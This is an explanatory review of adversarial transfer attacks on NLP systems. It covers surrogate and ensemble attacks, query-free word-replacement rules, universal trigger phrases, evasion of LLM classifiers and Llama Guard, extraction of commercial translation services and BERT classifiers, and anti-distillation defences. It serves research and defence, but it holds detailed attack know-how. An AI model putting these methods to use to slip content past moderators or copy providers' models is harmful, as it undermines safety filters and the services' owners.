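Breaking the results down by input type explains the remark better. BERT texts do transfer poorly to word-level models. They fooled the word2vec models 34.3% of the time, compared with 48.9% for texts made on GloVe models. Against character-level models, however, BERT was the best source of a different input type, at 32.8%, with ELMo next at 25.6%. It was also the best against ELMo models, at 40.8%, with GloVe next at 33.6%. Two thirds of the models in the grid are word-level, so an average over all targets mostly reflects the models on which BERT texts do worst relative to texts from other sources.

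This makes BERT a fairly safe surrogate for an attacker who doesn't know how the target splits text. Its rate was at least 32.8% for every type of input, while every other kind of surrogate dropped below 22% against the BERT group.

Two years earlier, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) had come to the opposite conclusion about BERT. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, they concluded that texts made on the most accurate model, BERT, transfer best. Their attack, TextFooler, ranks and replaces words much as PWWS does. It tries up to 50 near-synonyms per word and keeps only those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence close in meaning, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. They collected texts that fooled one model and tested two others on them, using IMDB reviews and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must classify the second sentence as following from the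 first, contradicting it, or doing neither.

The next table converts the reported accuracy into error rates for the four targets where BERT can be compared with another surrogate. The clean errors come from the 1,000 test texts that the team attacked.

| Task | Target | Clean error | Error on BERT's texts | Error on the other surrogate's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 10.8% | 15.9% | 25.1% (LSTM) |
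| IMDB | LSTM | 10.2% | 14.9% | 15.1% (CNN) |
| SNLI | InferSent | 15.7% | 41.8% | 50.6% (ESIM) |
| SNLI | ESIM | 13.5% | 45.4% | 37.3% (InferSent) |

BERT is the better surrogate in only one of the four rows, and the difference in the second row is negligible. The two studies therefore draw opposite conclusions from fairly similar tables. In both, BERT is an ordinary surrogate that does well against some targets and badly against others. The only firm result about BERT is that it was harder to fool than the older models.

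Subtracting the clean errors also makes the transfer on IMDB look smaller. Texts made to fool BERT raised the other models' error rates by only about five percentage points, although Jin and colleagues describe the transfer as moderate. BERT misclassified 9.8% of the texts made to fool the CNN, compared with 9.1% of ordinary reviews, so almost nothing transferred from the CNN to BERT.

Transfer looks far stronger on SNLI, where the table shows increases of 24 to 35 points, but some of this may not be error. Changing one word can alter the correct answer in an inference task. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the first sentence mentions a kid in a red hat, so "a kid is running" follows from it but "a girl is running" doesn't. When people labelled a sample of the SNLI texts made on BERT, their labels for the edited and original versions agreed 85% of the time, compared with 92% for a sample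 of film reviews. If an edit changes the meaning, two accurate models should both change their answer, but the transfer rate counts that as a success for the attacker.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker can depend less on any one surrogate by attacking an ensemble. Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores of several models and searched for replacements that change the average. If a replacement changes the score of only one of six models, the average moves by a sixth of that change. The search therefore tends to select replacements that affect several models, and those are more likely to affect a model outside the ensemble too. Averaging doesn't guarantee this, because a very large change in one score can outweigh small changes in the rest.

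Choosing the members by hand is awkward when there are 63 candidates, so the team scored each possible set S with a formula:

f(S) = (1/|T|) · Σₜ maxₛ minₐ r(s, t, a)

Here r(s, t, a) is the transfer rate from member s to target t under attack a, and T is the whole pool. For each target, the formula takes the lower of each member's transfer rates under the two attacks and keeps the highest of these. It then averages the results over the targets. A model in the set doesn't count as a surrogate for itself. The team started with random sets and improved them by merging good ones and swapping members at random.

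The resulting ensembles transferred better than single models, and usually better than ensembles picked by a senior researcher, especially at small ensemble sizes. In some settings, their average transfer rate exceeded the average base rate, so a varied ensemble can beat a surrogate that differs from the target only in its random initialisation.

Beyond six members, each addition raised the rate by less, plausibly because the formula improves the score only for targets that the new member fools better than every existing member does. The pool contains four kinds of tokenisation and a few architectures, so a handful of well-chosen models covers most of it, and a seventh mostly duplicates them. RoBERTa appears in all four of the six-member ensembles that the search found, which is consistent with it being unlike the rest of the grid. The number six is probably specific to this pool, and larger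 ensembles might keep raising the rate in a more varied one.

The team chose its ensembles using measured transfer rates to the same models it then tested them on, excluding only the ensembles' own members. An attacker targeting a service doesn't have these measurements for that service. The senior researcher relied less on the measurements, starting with the model whose texts transferred best and then adding models that differed from those already chosen. An attacker could do something similar with transfer rates measured among their own models.

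### Replacement rules that need no queries

Having found a good six-model ensemble, Yuan and colleagues used it to compile a list of word-replacement rules. They tried each permitted synonym for each word in the training texts and recorded how far the ensemble's score for the correct label fell and its scores for the other labels rose. They set each rule's priority by averaging these changes over all the texts where the replacement was possible. To attack a new text, they applied the highest-priority rules that fitted it until they had changed a set share of the words, at most 30%.

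The attacker never needs an answer from the target, and doesn't run the surrogates once the list exists. The table compares the rules with direct attacks and gives the average number of queries per text in brackets. The rates are shares of all the texts attacked, not transfer rates.

| Texts and target | Rules from the ensemble | Rules from word counts | PWWS | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 models | 69.0% (0) | 39.6% (0) | 69.1% (175.6) | 82.4% (380.6) |
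| AG News, BERT | 33.0% (0) | 19.7% (0) | 33.2% (178.2) | 65.5% (498.2) |
| MR, all 63 models | 87.7% (0) | 79.0% (0) | 92.0% (97.6) | 95.8% (130.5) |
| MR, BERT | 58.3% (0) | 45.1% (0) | 78.5% (98.2) | 92.8% (167.4) |

On AG News, a fixed list of word replacements did as well as an attack that queried the target about 176 times per text. In one published example, the only visible change to a story about NASA's budget was "cut" to "contract", and all 63 models misclassified the altered story.

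That parity reflects the weakness of PWWS as much as the strength of the rules. The GA, which also queries the target, succeeded 82.4% of the time on AG News, and against BERT it did twice as well as the rules. The rules may also change more words than PWWS does. PWWS can stop as soon as the label changes, but someone applying the rules without querying the target can't tell when that happens, and the procedure as the team describes it continues up to the limit. That limit is 30% of the words, which allows twelve replacements in an average AG News item of 43 words. Readers are more likely to notice twelve odd synonyms than two, and that many may also change the meaning.

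Some of the rules are questionable even when applied alone. One rule for positive film reviews replaces "average" with "mediocre". WordNet lists these as synonyms, but most readers would find "mediocre" harsher, so a classifier that moves towards "negative" is arguably correct.

### Rules from word counts alone

The second column of the table shows that little of this depends on neural networks. To explain why the rules work, the team calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between words and labels, which compares how often a word appears with a label with how often it would if the two were unrelated. Synonyms often had very different values. In the MR training set, "toilet" is strongly associated with negative reviews and "bathroom" with positive ones. The values suggest that each word occurs there with only one of the labels, perhaps in just a few snippets. A model trained on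 those snippets can learn the association even though it has nothing to do with the quality of a film.

The team then built a second list of rules from these associations alone. With w as the original word, v as its replacement and z as the correct label, the priority of a rule is:

h = [PMI(w, z) − PMI(v, z)] + Σ [PMI(v, z′) − PMI(w, z′)]

The sum runs over every other label z′. A rule scores highly if the new word is linked less strongly than the old word to the correct label and more strongly to the wrong labels. Anyone who has the training texts can calculate the score without training a surrogate.

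On MR, these rules succeeded 79.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for rules from the ensemble. On AG News, the rates were 39.6% and 69.0%. Accidental patterns in the training data may therefore account for most of the transfer on MR and a good part of it on AG News. The ensemble adds information about how networks use those patterns and about the contexts in which a replacement works.

The main reason for caution is that both lists come from the same texts the 63 targets were trained on, while a commercial provider's training data is normally secret. The rates also come mostly from models in the pool that the team used to choose the ensemble, and the 63 targets include the ensemble's six members.

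### Unseen models and other training data

Yuan and colleagues checked one of these objections by repeating the procedure on SNLI. They adapted the 63 models to the inference task, found a new six-model ensemble, derived new rules, and applied them to three models they had not used in the earlier steps. The rules succeeded 72.4% of the time against ESIM, 73.8% against a decomposable-attention model and 68.4% against XLNet, a pre-trained language model. TextFooler, which queried the same targets about 24 times per text, scored 72.9%, 75.8% and 67.7%.

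The rules evidently work on architectures outside the pool. XLNet's result also shows that pre-training doesn't always protect as well as it did for BERT on AG News. But the rules again come from SNLI's own training set, so the objection about shared data still stands. The test also uses the task where a changed word is most likely to change the correct answer, and the 30% limit allows about two replacements in a typical eight-word sentence. The three unseen models were not tested on news or film reviews, where success would have been easier to interpret.

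A different kind of attack gives better evidence on training data. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* describes how to find a single phrase that pushes a classifier towards the wrong label when placed in front of any text. A generator proposes fluent phrases, and a gradient search steers it towards those that raise the classifier's error. For the film-review experiments, the researchers barred a list of sentiment words so that the phrase wouldn't just change the review's meaning.

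They trained one LSTM on IMDB film reviews and another on SST, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. Phrases found on the SST model lowered the IMDB model's accuracy by 28.9 points on positive reviews and 18.1 points on negative ones. Phrases found on the IMDB model lowered the SST model's accuracy by 33.7 points on positive reviews and 30.1 points on negative ones. Adversarial phrases can therefore transfer between models trained on different data, although both collections are English film reviews and the two models have the same architecture.

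For comparison, an eight-word phrase cut the accuracy of the SST model it was made for by 62 points on positive texts and 74 on negative ones. The transferred phrases therefore kept roughly a quarter to a half of their effect, if they were originally about as strong.

The same study tested transfer between architectures in both directions, and its results differ from the table of 63 models. As mentioned earlier, phrases from an LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy by 14 points on positive texts and 51 on negative ones. Phrases from BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 and 25 points. The average drop was about 33 points each way, so BERT was no harder to fool than the LSTM. However, each figure probably depends on a single phrase, and the spread from 14 to 51 suggests that luck plays a large part. Synonym replacement tests hundreds of separate edits, so the evidence is stronger for the asymmetry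 that Yuan and colleagues found.

An attacker can use a universal phrase without running trials on the target or doing new work for each text. But a provider can easily block the phrase after noticing that thousands of messages begin with the same words. Human judges rated 44% of the texts with these phrases as natural, compared with 83% of unaltered texts.

### Language models as classifiers

None of the models so far is a language model that answers questions and follows instructions. A table by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TF-Attack*, comes closest to repeating the experiment with such models. They ran BERT-Attack, which replaces words with alternatives that BERT suggests, on IMDB reviews with five models as surrogates: a CNN, an LSTM, BERT, a version of LLaMA trained further on the task, and Baichuan, another large language model. They tested the resulting texts on all five and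 on ChatGPT, which served only as a target.

The attack succeeded 86% to 95% of the time on the model it was searching and 8.7% to 27.2% of the time on the others. ChatGPT misjudged 11.2% of the texts made by attacking the CNN and 16.2% of those made by attacking LLaMA, with the other surrogates in between. For five of the six targets, one of the two large language models was the best surrogate, usually by a few points. BERT was the worst surrogate against three of the six, which is another reason to doubt that an accurate model is necessarily a good surrogate.

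These rates are lower than most among the older models on AG News, but the attack and the texts also differ, so the comparison shows little about how robustness has changed. The team attributes the poor transfer to differences in which words each model relies on. In their example sentence, BERT's output depended heavily on a few words, while LLaMA's depended about equally on all of them.

The paper's own method, TF-Attack, uses ChatGPT instead of the surrogate to rank the words to attack, and adds typos, paraphrases and meaningless user names. It raised the success rates on ChatGPT by 15 to 22 points, to between 26% and 39%. But because ChatGPT helped choose the words, this is no longer a pure transfer test. In a sample of IMDB reviews, readers' agreement with the true label also fell, from 88% for the originals to 79% for the altered texts.

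*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports a test of Llama Guard 2, Meta's language model for content moderation, on texts from gradient attacks on BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers. On the Jigsaw comments, only 1.8% to 3.1% of the texts transferred. However, the study counts only texts that Llama Guard classified correctly before the attack, and it caught only about 6.5% of the toxic comments because its list of forbidden content doesn't cover ordinary rudeness. Few toxic comments could therefore count as transfers. On ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements about groups of people that Llama Guard's rules do cover, 8% to 15% of all texts transferred. The rate was 31% to 42% among the toxic texts, which are the ones an attacker wants to get through.

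*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, with only a written instruction and no further training. PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model makes typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases according to fixed instructions, succeeded at most 1.15% of the time. This was a direct attack, so transfer would presumably have done no better. The result doesn't rule out small edits altogether, because PromptAttack doesn't search word by word as PWWS does. Sultana and colleagues didn't run a word-by-word attack, and they point out that such attacks rely on output probabilities that modern language models don't expose.

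Their own attack uses language models to rewrite the text instead of making small edits. One model explains why the target classified the text as it did, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks that the meaning has survived. This repeats for up to eight rounds. The rewritten texts fooled other public classifiers between 68% and 100% of the time. Those classifiers were smaller, specialised models, so the result shows transfer from large models to small ones, not the reverse.

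These rates are less alarming than they look because, as Sultana and colleagues acknowledge, many of the rewritten texts no longer meant the same thing. When they read through the results, they found that hateful and toxic comments had often become less aggressive, spam had often lost its links and phone numbers, and some fake news contained invented scenarios that had passed the similarity check. A classifier that accepts a politer version of an insult may be right, and the paper doesn't separate those cases from real failures.

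## Copied translation models used against Google, Bing and Systran

Yuan and colleagues could pick a surrogate that resembled its target because they had built both. An attacker can't do that with a commercial service, but can train a surrogate on the service's answers. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) did this with the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. They then used the copies to make adversarial inputs and sent those inputs to the original services. They also tried inputs made with a model that wasn't trained on Google's answers, and the comparison gives some idea of how much copying a service improves transfer.

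### Extracting a translation model

Earlier studies had extracted classifiers, which return a single label per call. A translation service returns a whole sentence, so each call gives someone copying the model more to learn from.

The attacker first collects sentences in one language. For English to German, the team took the English side of WMT14, a public research collection of about 4.5 million sentence pairs, and ignored the human translations. They sent the sentences to each service and stored the German that came back. Then they trained a local network on these new pairs as if the service's translations were correct. For an English sentence x and the service's translation y₁ … yₙ, training reduces the loss

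L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where p is the probability that the copy gives to the service's next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is high when the copy gives the service's wording a low probability, so reducing it pushes the copy towards the same translation. The services didn't reveal their own probabilities, and the team had only the finished text to work from.

Wallace and colleagues measured the result in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short word sequences also occur in a reference translation. The first four rows below compare the services and their copies with human translations. The last row uses the service's own output as the reference, so it measures how similar the two systems are.

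| BLEU, English to German | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, service | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| News, copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| TED talks, service | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| TED talks, copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| News, copy against service | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 |

The copies came within 0.6 BLEU of the services on news and within 0.9 on talks, a kind of text the copies had not been trained on. The method also worked for Nepali to English, where there is much less public training data. After about two million queries, the copy scored 22.0, Google 22.1 and the best public system 15.1.

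### Similarity matters more than quality

Someone who wants a cheap translator only cares about the first four rows. An attacker who wants a surrogate cares more about the last row, because the surrogate needs to make the same mistakes as the target. A copy that translated better than Google would be a worse surrogate on the inputs that Google gets wrong and the copy gets right. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Jagielski and colleagues (2020) with distinguishing accuracy extraction, which reproduces a model's predictions on natural inputs, from fidelity extraction, which reproduces them even on adversarial inputs.

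In one of the published translations, a copy repeated the original's mistake. Systran translated "boson", in a sentence about physics, as "Sohn", the German for "son", and so did its copy. A model trained independently would be unlikely to make this error. The other two services and their copies translated the word correctly.

Agreement of 65 to 69 BLEU is hard to interpret without a comparison. In a smaller trial with their own German-to-English models, Wallace and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same data with different random starts, and the two models scored 62.1 against each other. A copy trained on one model's translations scored 69.7 against that model. Copying thus produced a closer match than retraining on the original data, the method Yuan and colleagues used to make the pairs for their base transfer rate. When the copy used a different architecture and different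 sentences, agreement fell to 63.2, barely above the retrained pair, even with three times as many queries. That case is more realistic, since an attacker doesn't know the original model's architecture or training sentences. The 62.1 isn't a baseline for the commercial services, because their figures come from English-to-German translation and far more data.

### Four kinds of error

An attacker who has the copy's weights can use gradients to estimate which replacement tokens will push the translation towards a chosen error. At each position, the team tested the 50 most promising candidates on the copy, kept the best, and repeated the process.

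The researchers looked for four kinds of error. The first was a targeted flip, in which a small edit changes one chosen word of the translation into another chosen word. In their example, Google correctly translated a message from someone who says they are going to die because it is over 100°F. When the researchers changed 100 to 102, the temperature in the German translation became 22°C, or about 72°F.

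The second was gibberish that a service translates as a threat or an obscenity. Unlike the adversarial texts described so far, this input is supposed to be meaningless to a reader. But the garbled example in the paper still contains recognisable pieces of the threat, so a person might well understand it much as Google translated it.

The other two used universal phrases, like those that fooled the film-review classifiers. One phrase ruined the translation. The other made the service leave out the phrase and everything after it, so someone reading only the German would not see the end of the message.

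### Transfer rates

The team tested flips and gibberish on 200 news sentences. For the flips, they picked a random word in the translation and tried to turn it into its opposite. For the gibberish, they replaced as many tokens as they could without changing the copy's translation. The last column of the table is the success rate on the copy multiplied by the transfer rate, which gives the share of all sentences that would cause an error on the service.

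| Attack | Service | Success on the copy | Transfer rate | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Targeted flip | Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Targeted flip | Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Gibberish | Google | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Gibberish | Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Gibberish | Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

The end-to-end figures may be slightly too low. Wallace and colleagues define the transfer rate as a share of the attacks that succeeded on the copy. For Google flips, 175 sentences succeeded on the copy, and 22.0% of 175 is 38.5, which isn't a whole number. All six transfer rates are multiples of 0.5%, as shares of 200 would be. If the team divided by all 200 sentences, 22% is already the end-to-end rate for Google flips, and the transfer rate is about 25%.

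Clean error, which made the TextBugger results hard to interpret, is much less of a problem here because a flip counts only if the service produces one particular wrong word, which it would rarely do by accident. A change in meaning is harder to rule out. The team barred the attack from inserting the opposite word or its synonyms, but they don't report having people check whether the edited sentences kept their meaning. The edits changed 10% to 13% of the tokens, so a few of the outputs counted as errors could be fair translations of sentences whose meaning had changed.

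The universal phrases did much better, perhaps because the search had to find phrases that worked across many sentences and so couldn't rely on the quirks of one. The team tried each type on only one service. With the disruptive phrase added, Systran's translations scored 5.46 BLEU against its translations of the original sentences. Two random additions of the same length gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8, so an odd ending alone doesn't explain the drop. The phrase that hides text worked on Bing for 76 of 100 inputs, but those inputs combined ten openings with ten endings, so they were less varied than 100 unrelated inputs would be.

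### Did the attacker need to copy the service?

To test whether extraction was necessary, Wallace and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture as the copies on the same English sentences from WMT14, but used human translations instead of Google's. Attacks made on this network transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which the team describes as about half the rate for the copy. The copy's rate for gibberish attacks was 17.5%, which suggests that the 8.8% is also for gibberish attacks.

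This is better evidence for the value of similarity than anything in the TextBugger study, because the two surrogates differ only in which service's translations they were trained on. The size of the benefit is uncertain. If the control also used about 180 texts, sampling error alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from just over one to about three and a half.

The control also matters for query limits, which the paper doesn't discuss. At a transfer rate of 8.8%, the attacker sends about 11 finished texts per success, and at 17.5% about 6. Extraction therefore saves between five and six calls per success, but collecting the training data took about 4.5 million calls. An attacker would need nearly 800,000 successes before the copy had saved as many calls as it had used. A smaller set of queries might produce a good enough copy and lower that figure. Extraction makes sense when calls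 cost almost nothing, but an attacker with few calls available would still do better with public data, despite the lower transfer rate, unless they also wanted the translator itself.

### The $10 estimate

Wallace and colleagues estimated in 2020 that an attacker could collect the English-to-German data for about $10 by scraping a service's free public demo. They assumed that each of the 4,468,840 sentences would take five seconds, for a total of 6,207 machine hours. The cheapest cloud machine they could find cost $0.0016 an hour. One machine would need more than eight months, but a hundred would finish in under three days at the same total cost.

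The $10 estimate leaves out the cost of training the copy and assumes that the service never blocks the scraper. It also applies only to services without a rate limit, though the team pointed out that many public translation demos had none. Translating the same text through the official interfaces would have cost $12,803 at Google's price per character, or $6,000 for a month's subscription to Bing's. Those sums would deter a prankster, but hardly a company that wanted a competing translator. Under a call limit, the time needed for extraction depends on the limit and on how many accounts the attacker has.

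### Translations that mislead the copier

Wallace and colleagues also tested a defence that makes each answer less useful to a copier without limiting the number of calls. Most sentences have several acceptable translations, so the defended service searches for one that is accurate but would push a copy's training in the wrong direction.

For each request, the service first produces its normal translation y and then 100 alternatives. It discards any alternative whose BLEU score against y falls below a threshold. For y and for each remaining alternative ỹ, it computes the gradient that a copier training on that translation would follow:

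g = ∇L(x, y) and g̃ = ∇L(x, ỹ)

The service returns the ỹ whose gradient makes the largest angle with g. It doesn't know the copier's model, so it calculates these gradients on ten saved versions of a translation model of its own. If no alternative passes the threshold, or the angle is small, it returns the normal translation, which happened for 62% to 73% of sentences, depending on the threshold.

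The team trained copies of a local German-to-English model with and without the defence, made gibberish attacks on each copy, and tested the attacks on the original model.

| BLEU threshold | Copy against original, BLEU | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

The service's own quality also fell. At one setting it dropped from 34.6 to 33.8 BLEU, while the copy dropped from 34.5 to 32.7. A provider would have to decide whether lowering a copier's score by 1.8 points is worth losing 0.8 points for every customer. It would also have to generate and score 100 extra translations per request.

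No defence of this kind could reduce transfer to zero, because separately trained models share some weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of the same dataset and found that attacks transferred between them 11.5% of the time, which gives a rough floor. Measured from that floor, extraction added 26.5 points, and the defence removed between 5.5 and 11 of them, or about 20% to 40%. Two models trained on the same data would probably give a higher floor, which would mean the defence removed a larger share of the transfer that extraction added.

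The defence reduced agreement between the copy and the original far more than it reduced transfer. At the strictest setting, the two agreed less than two separately trained models had in the earlier trial (53.5 against 62.1), yet 27% of the attacks still transferred. Agreement on ordinary sentences evidently isn't a reliable guide to shared weaknesses. The test favoured the defender, because the copier used the same type of network as the models the defender used to calculate the misleading gradients, and did not try to undo the changes.

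### Copying language models

Wallace and colleagues' attacks date from April 2020, and they reported the vulnerabilities to all three companies. In *Translate your gibberish* (2023), Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues made Google, DeepL and Yandex produce wrong and offensive translations, but they attacked the services directly, without a surrogate model.

The closest parallel to the two-phase design comes from programming. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, trained medium-sized models on an OpenAI model's answers to coding tasks, including translation from one programming language to another. Using these copies, they found up to 9.5% more adversarial examples than existing methods did. That figure is a gain over other methods, so it can't be compared with the transfer rates above. The copies also outperformed the original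 by about 10% on average, after the team filtered poor answers out of the training data. That filtering may be a mistake when the goal is a surrogate, because it removes errors that the copy should learn.

Translation was probably an easy case because it is a single task. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models to copy ChatGPT. A model trained on about 6,000 generated factual questions and answers came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. Training on tens of thousands of general conversations did not improve accuracy on knowledge and coding tests, although crowd workers rated the resulting model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better about 70% of the time. It had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. The starting models had at most 13 billion parameters and were weak by today's standards, so broad copying may work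 better now.

More recent evidence confirms that a copied model can perform well without closely resembling the original. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of copying a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion one with 1,000 queries each. A method that kept only the extracted answers reached 61.05% accuracy on a set of standard tests, almost level with the best method at 61.12%. Its responses scored 0.073 for similarity to the original's, compared with 0.349 for the most similar copy. More queries did not reliably help. When the team raised the number to 10,000, two of the four methods they tested kept their accuracy but became much less similar to the original. A limit on calls may therefore hinder a copier less than its size suggests, although the team did not test whether adversarial texts transferred.

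The idea of misleading the copier has also returned. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to adjust how a language model chooses each token so that its written-out reasoning becomes poor training material. ("Distillation" means training one model on another's outputs, and companies now often use the word for extraction.) Customers may notice the difference, since *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the method sometimes made a model switch languages partway through its reasoning on an English question, even though the final answer was correct.

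The damage to the copy may also be temporary. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small copies on such altered reasoning, then trained them further by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Unless the alteration was extreme, the copies became almost as accurate as one trained on unaltered reasoning. Altering the reasoning may therefore do little to stop competitors, but it could still hinder attackers who use a copy to craft adversarial texts. They need a copy that behaves like the original model, and rewarding correct answers improves its mathematics without making it more like the original. To restore the likeness, they would have to get more answers from the service.

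Despite these doubts, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), recommends that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. If a company can tell copiers from ordinary customers, this spares the customers the loss of quality that the 2020 defence imposed on everyone.

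That is difficult when the copier spreads its requests across many accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three rival laboratories sent its Claude models more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of under 700 requests per account, fewer than many honest customers make. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Javaheri and colleagues note that earlier allegations of this sort drew rebuttals.

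In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* estimated that the company's new safeguards reduce harvested data by around 90% to 99%. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the figure comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold. The article also mentions Claude's reasoning transcripts, which copiers value because they show how the model solves a problem. Wallace and colleagues copied three translation services without such transcripts, using only the translations that every customer receives.

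## Paid classifiers built on a public BERT model

Wallace and colleagues had to copy the translation services without knowing what networks the companies used. Many text classifiers are easier to copy because their providers start with a public pre-trained model such as BERT. They add an output layer for their own labels and then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The smaller public version of BERT has about 110 million weights, and an output layer for four labels adds only about 3,000. Fine-tuning usually changes the other weights only slightly, so anyone who downloads the same public model has a close approximation of nearly all the provider's weights.

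### A grey-box attack with 1,000 queries

Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, call the attacker's position grey-box because it combines white-box access to the public model with black-box access to the classifier built on it. They assume the attacker knows which public model the provider used, but not the added layers or the training data. The service returns a probability for each label and either limits queries or charges for them.

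The first targets were LSTMs built on GloVe, so only the word embeddings were public. The attacker sends the service single words and scores each one by the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. The sum of the scores of an article's words predicts the article's label. On a fake-news detector, this prediction was right for 97.4% of 4,000 articles.

Scoring the detector's entire vocabulary would take 43,348 calls. Pal and Tople instead queried about 1,000 common words and trained a small model to predict the other scores from the words' GloVe embeddings. To attack an article, they replaced its highest-scoring words with words that had similar embeddings but scored towards the wrong label. An attacker can edit any number of articles this way without further calls.

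Replacing at most 20% of the words changed the label of about 95% of film reviews and 80% of news articles. Attempts to get newsgroup posts classified under a particular wrong topic succeeded 75% of the time with six topics and 41% with twenty. The six-topic result required a much looser search, through the 300 nearest neighbours of each word instead of 20.

The public embeddings may have contributed little to this success. The small model correctly predicted 89.3% of the unqueried words when the provider left the embeddings unchanged and 62.4% when the provider fine-tuned them, compared with 52.5% for a classifier that had never used GloVe. Yet the attack worked better on the fine-tuned detector, at 80% compared with 65%. Good predictions for unqueried words therefore can't have mattered much, and the attack's success probably came mostly from the 1,000 common words that the attacker had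 looked up.

Some replacements also change the meaning. In the published examples, a "terrible plot" becomes an "unspeakable assassination", and a comedy's "few" laughs become "several". Pal and Tople don't report a test with human readers.

The word-score attack failed against a fake-news detector built on BERT, but two cruder edits, cutting sentences and adding them, worked. In the training data, 72% of real articles and 45% of fake ones reached BERT's maximum length of 512 tokens, so the detector had learned to associate short articles with fake news. Cutting sentences from 100 real articles lowered its accuracy on them from about 90% to 12%. Adding sentences from a real article to 100 short fake articles lowered its accuracy from 100% to 61%, although the added sentences were true and so made those articles partly true.

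Neither edit requires BERT's weights. Pal and Tople used the public model to explain the second result, showing that the padded articles moved closer to the real one in BERT's representation. They didn't compare this with padding chosen without BERT. The study does show why a provider can't easily move away from the public weights: fine-tuning BERT at a thousand times the original learning rate cut the detector's accuracy from 92% to 70%.

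### Extracting a BERT classifier

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) combines a public starting model with model extraction. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on four datasets and treated the resulting classifiers as paid services, so none of the targets was a live product.

The team assumed that an attacker wouldn't have the service's training texts. They sent Amazon reviews to the Trustpilot, Yelp and Blog classifiers and CNN and Daily Mail articles to the AG News classifier, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of public BERT on the returned probabilities. The table gives the results when the number of queries equalled the size of the service's training set. The team estimated the prices from Google's rates at the time.

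| Dataset | Task | Queries | Service accuracy | Copy accuracy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot (US) | Sentiment | 22,142 | 85.5% | 85.3% | $22.10 |
| Yelp | Sentiment | 520,000 | 95.6% | 94.1% | $520 |
| AG News | Four news topics | 112,000 | 94.5% | 90.5% | $112 |
| Blog | Ten blog topics | 7,098 | 97.1% | 88.2% | $7.10 |

IBM's rates were three times as high. The team also tested every service with each source of queries, and with five times as many queries. In nearly all of these tests, the copy reached 85% to 99% of the service's accuracy.

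Far fewer queries were often enough. With a tenth as many, about 11,200 calls, the AG News copy still reached 89.1%. The Blog copy fell to 36.8% with a tenth of its queries, but that was only about 710 calls. A cap of a few hundred calls per customer might therefore stop extraction on a task like Blog, but a cap of ten thousand would hardly hinder it on AG News.

### Transfer from the copies

He and colleagues attacked the copies by using their gradients to find the words that most affected the output, then misspelling those words. They also ran DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler, treating the copies as black boxes. Each cell below gives the share of adversarial texts that the service misclassified, first for a copy made with one query per training text and then for a copy made with five.

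| Attack on the copy | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based misspelling | 48.6% / 47.3% | 35.5% / 43.3% | 47.5% / 53.6% | 64.9% / 76.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 18.4% / 18.2% | 18.5% / 25.7% | 25.6% / 35.3% | 52.9% / 67.8% |
| TextBugger | 21.3% / 21.1% | 16.3% / 21.3% | 16.1% / 24.7% | 41.2% / 62.7% |
| TextFooler | 27.5% / 27.1% | 17.3% / 21.9% | 18.5% / 24.9% | 34.7% / 64.4% |

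These rates include clean errors, which are mistakes the classifier makes on unmodified text. On Trustpilot the clean error is 14.5%, so DeepWordBug may have added only about four points. Clean errors matter much less on AG News (5.5%) and Blog (2.9%).

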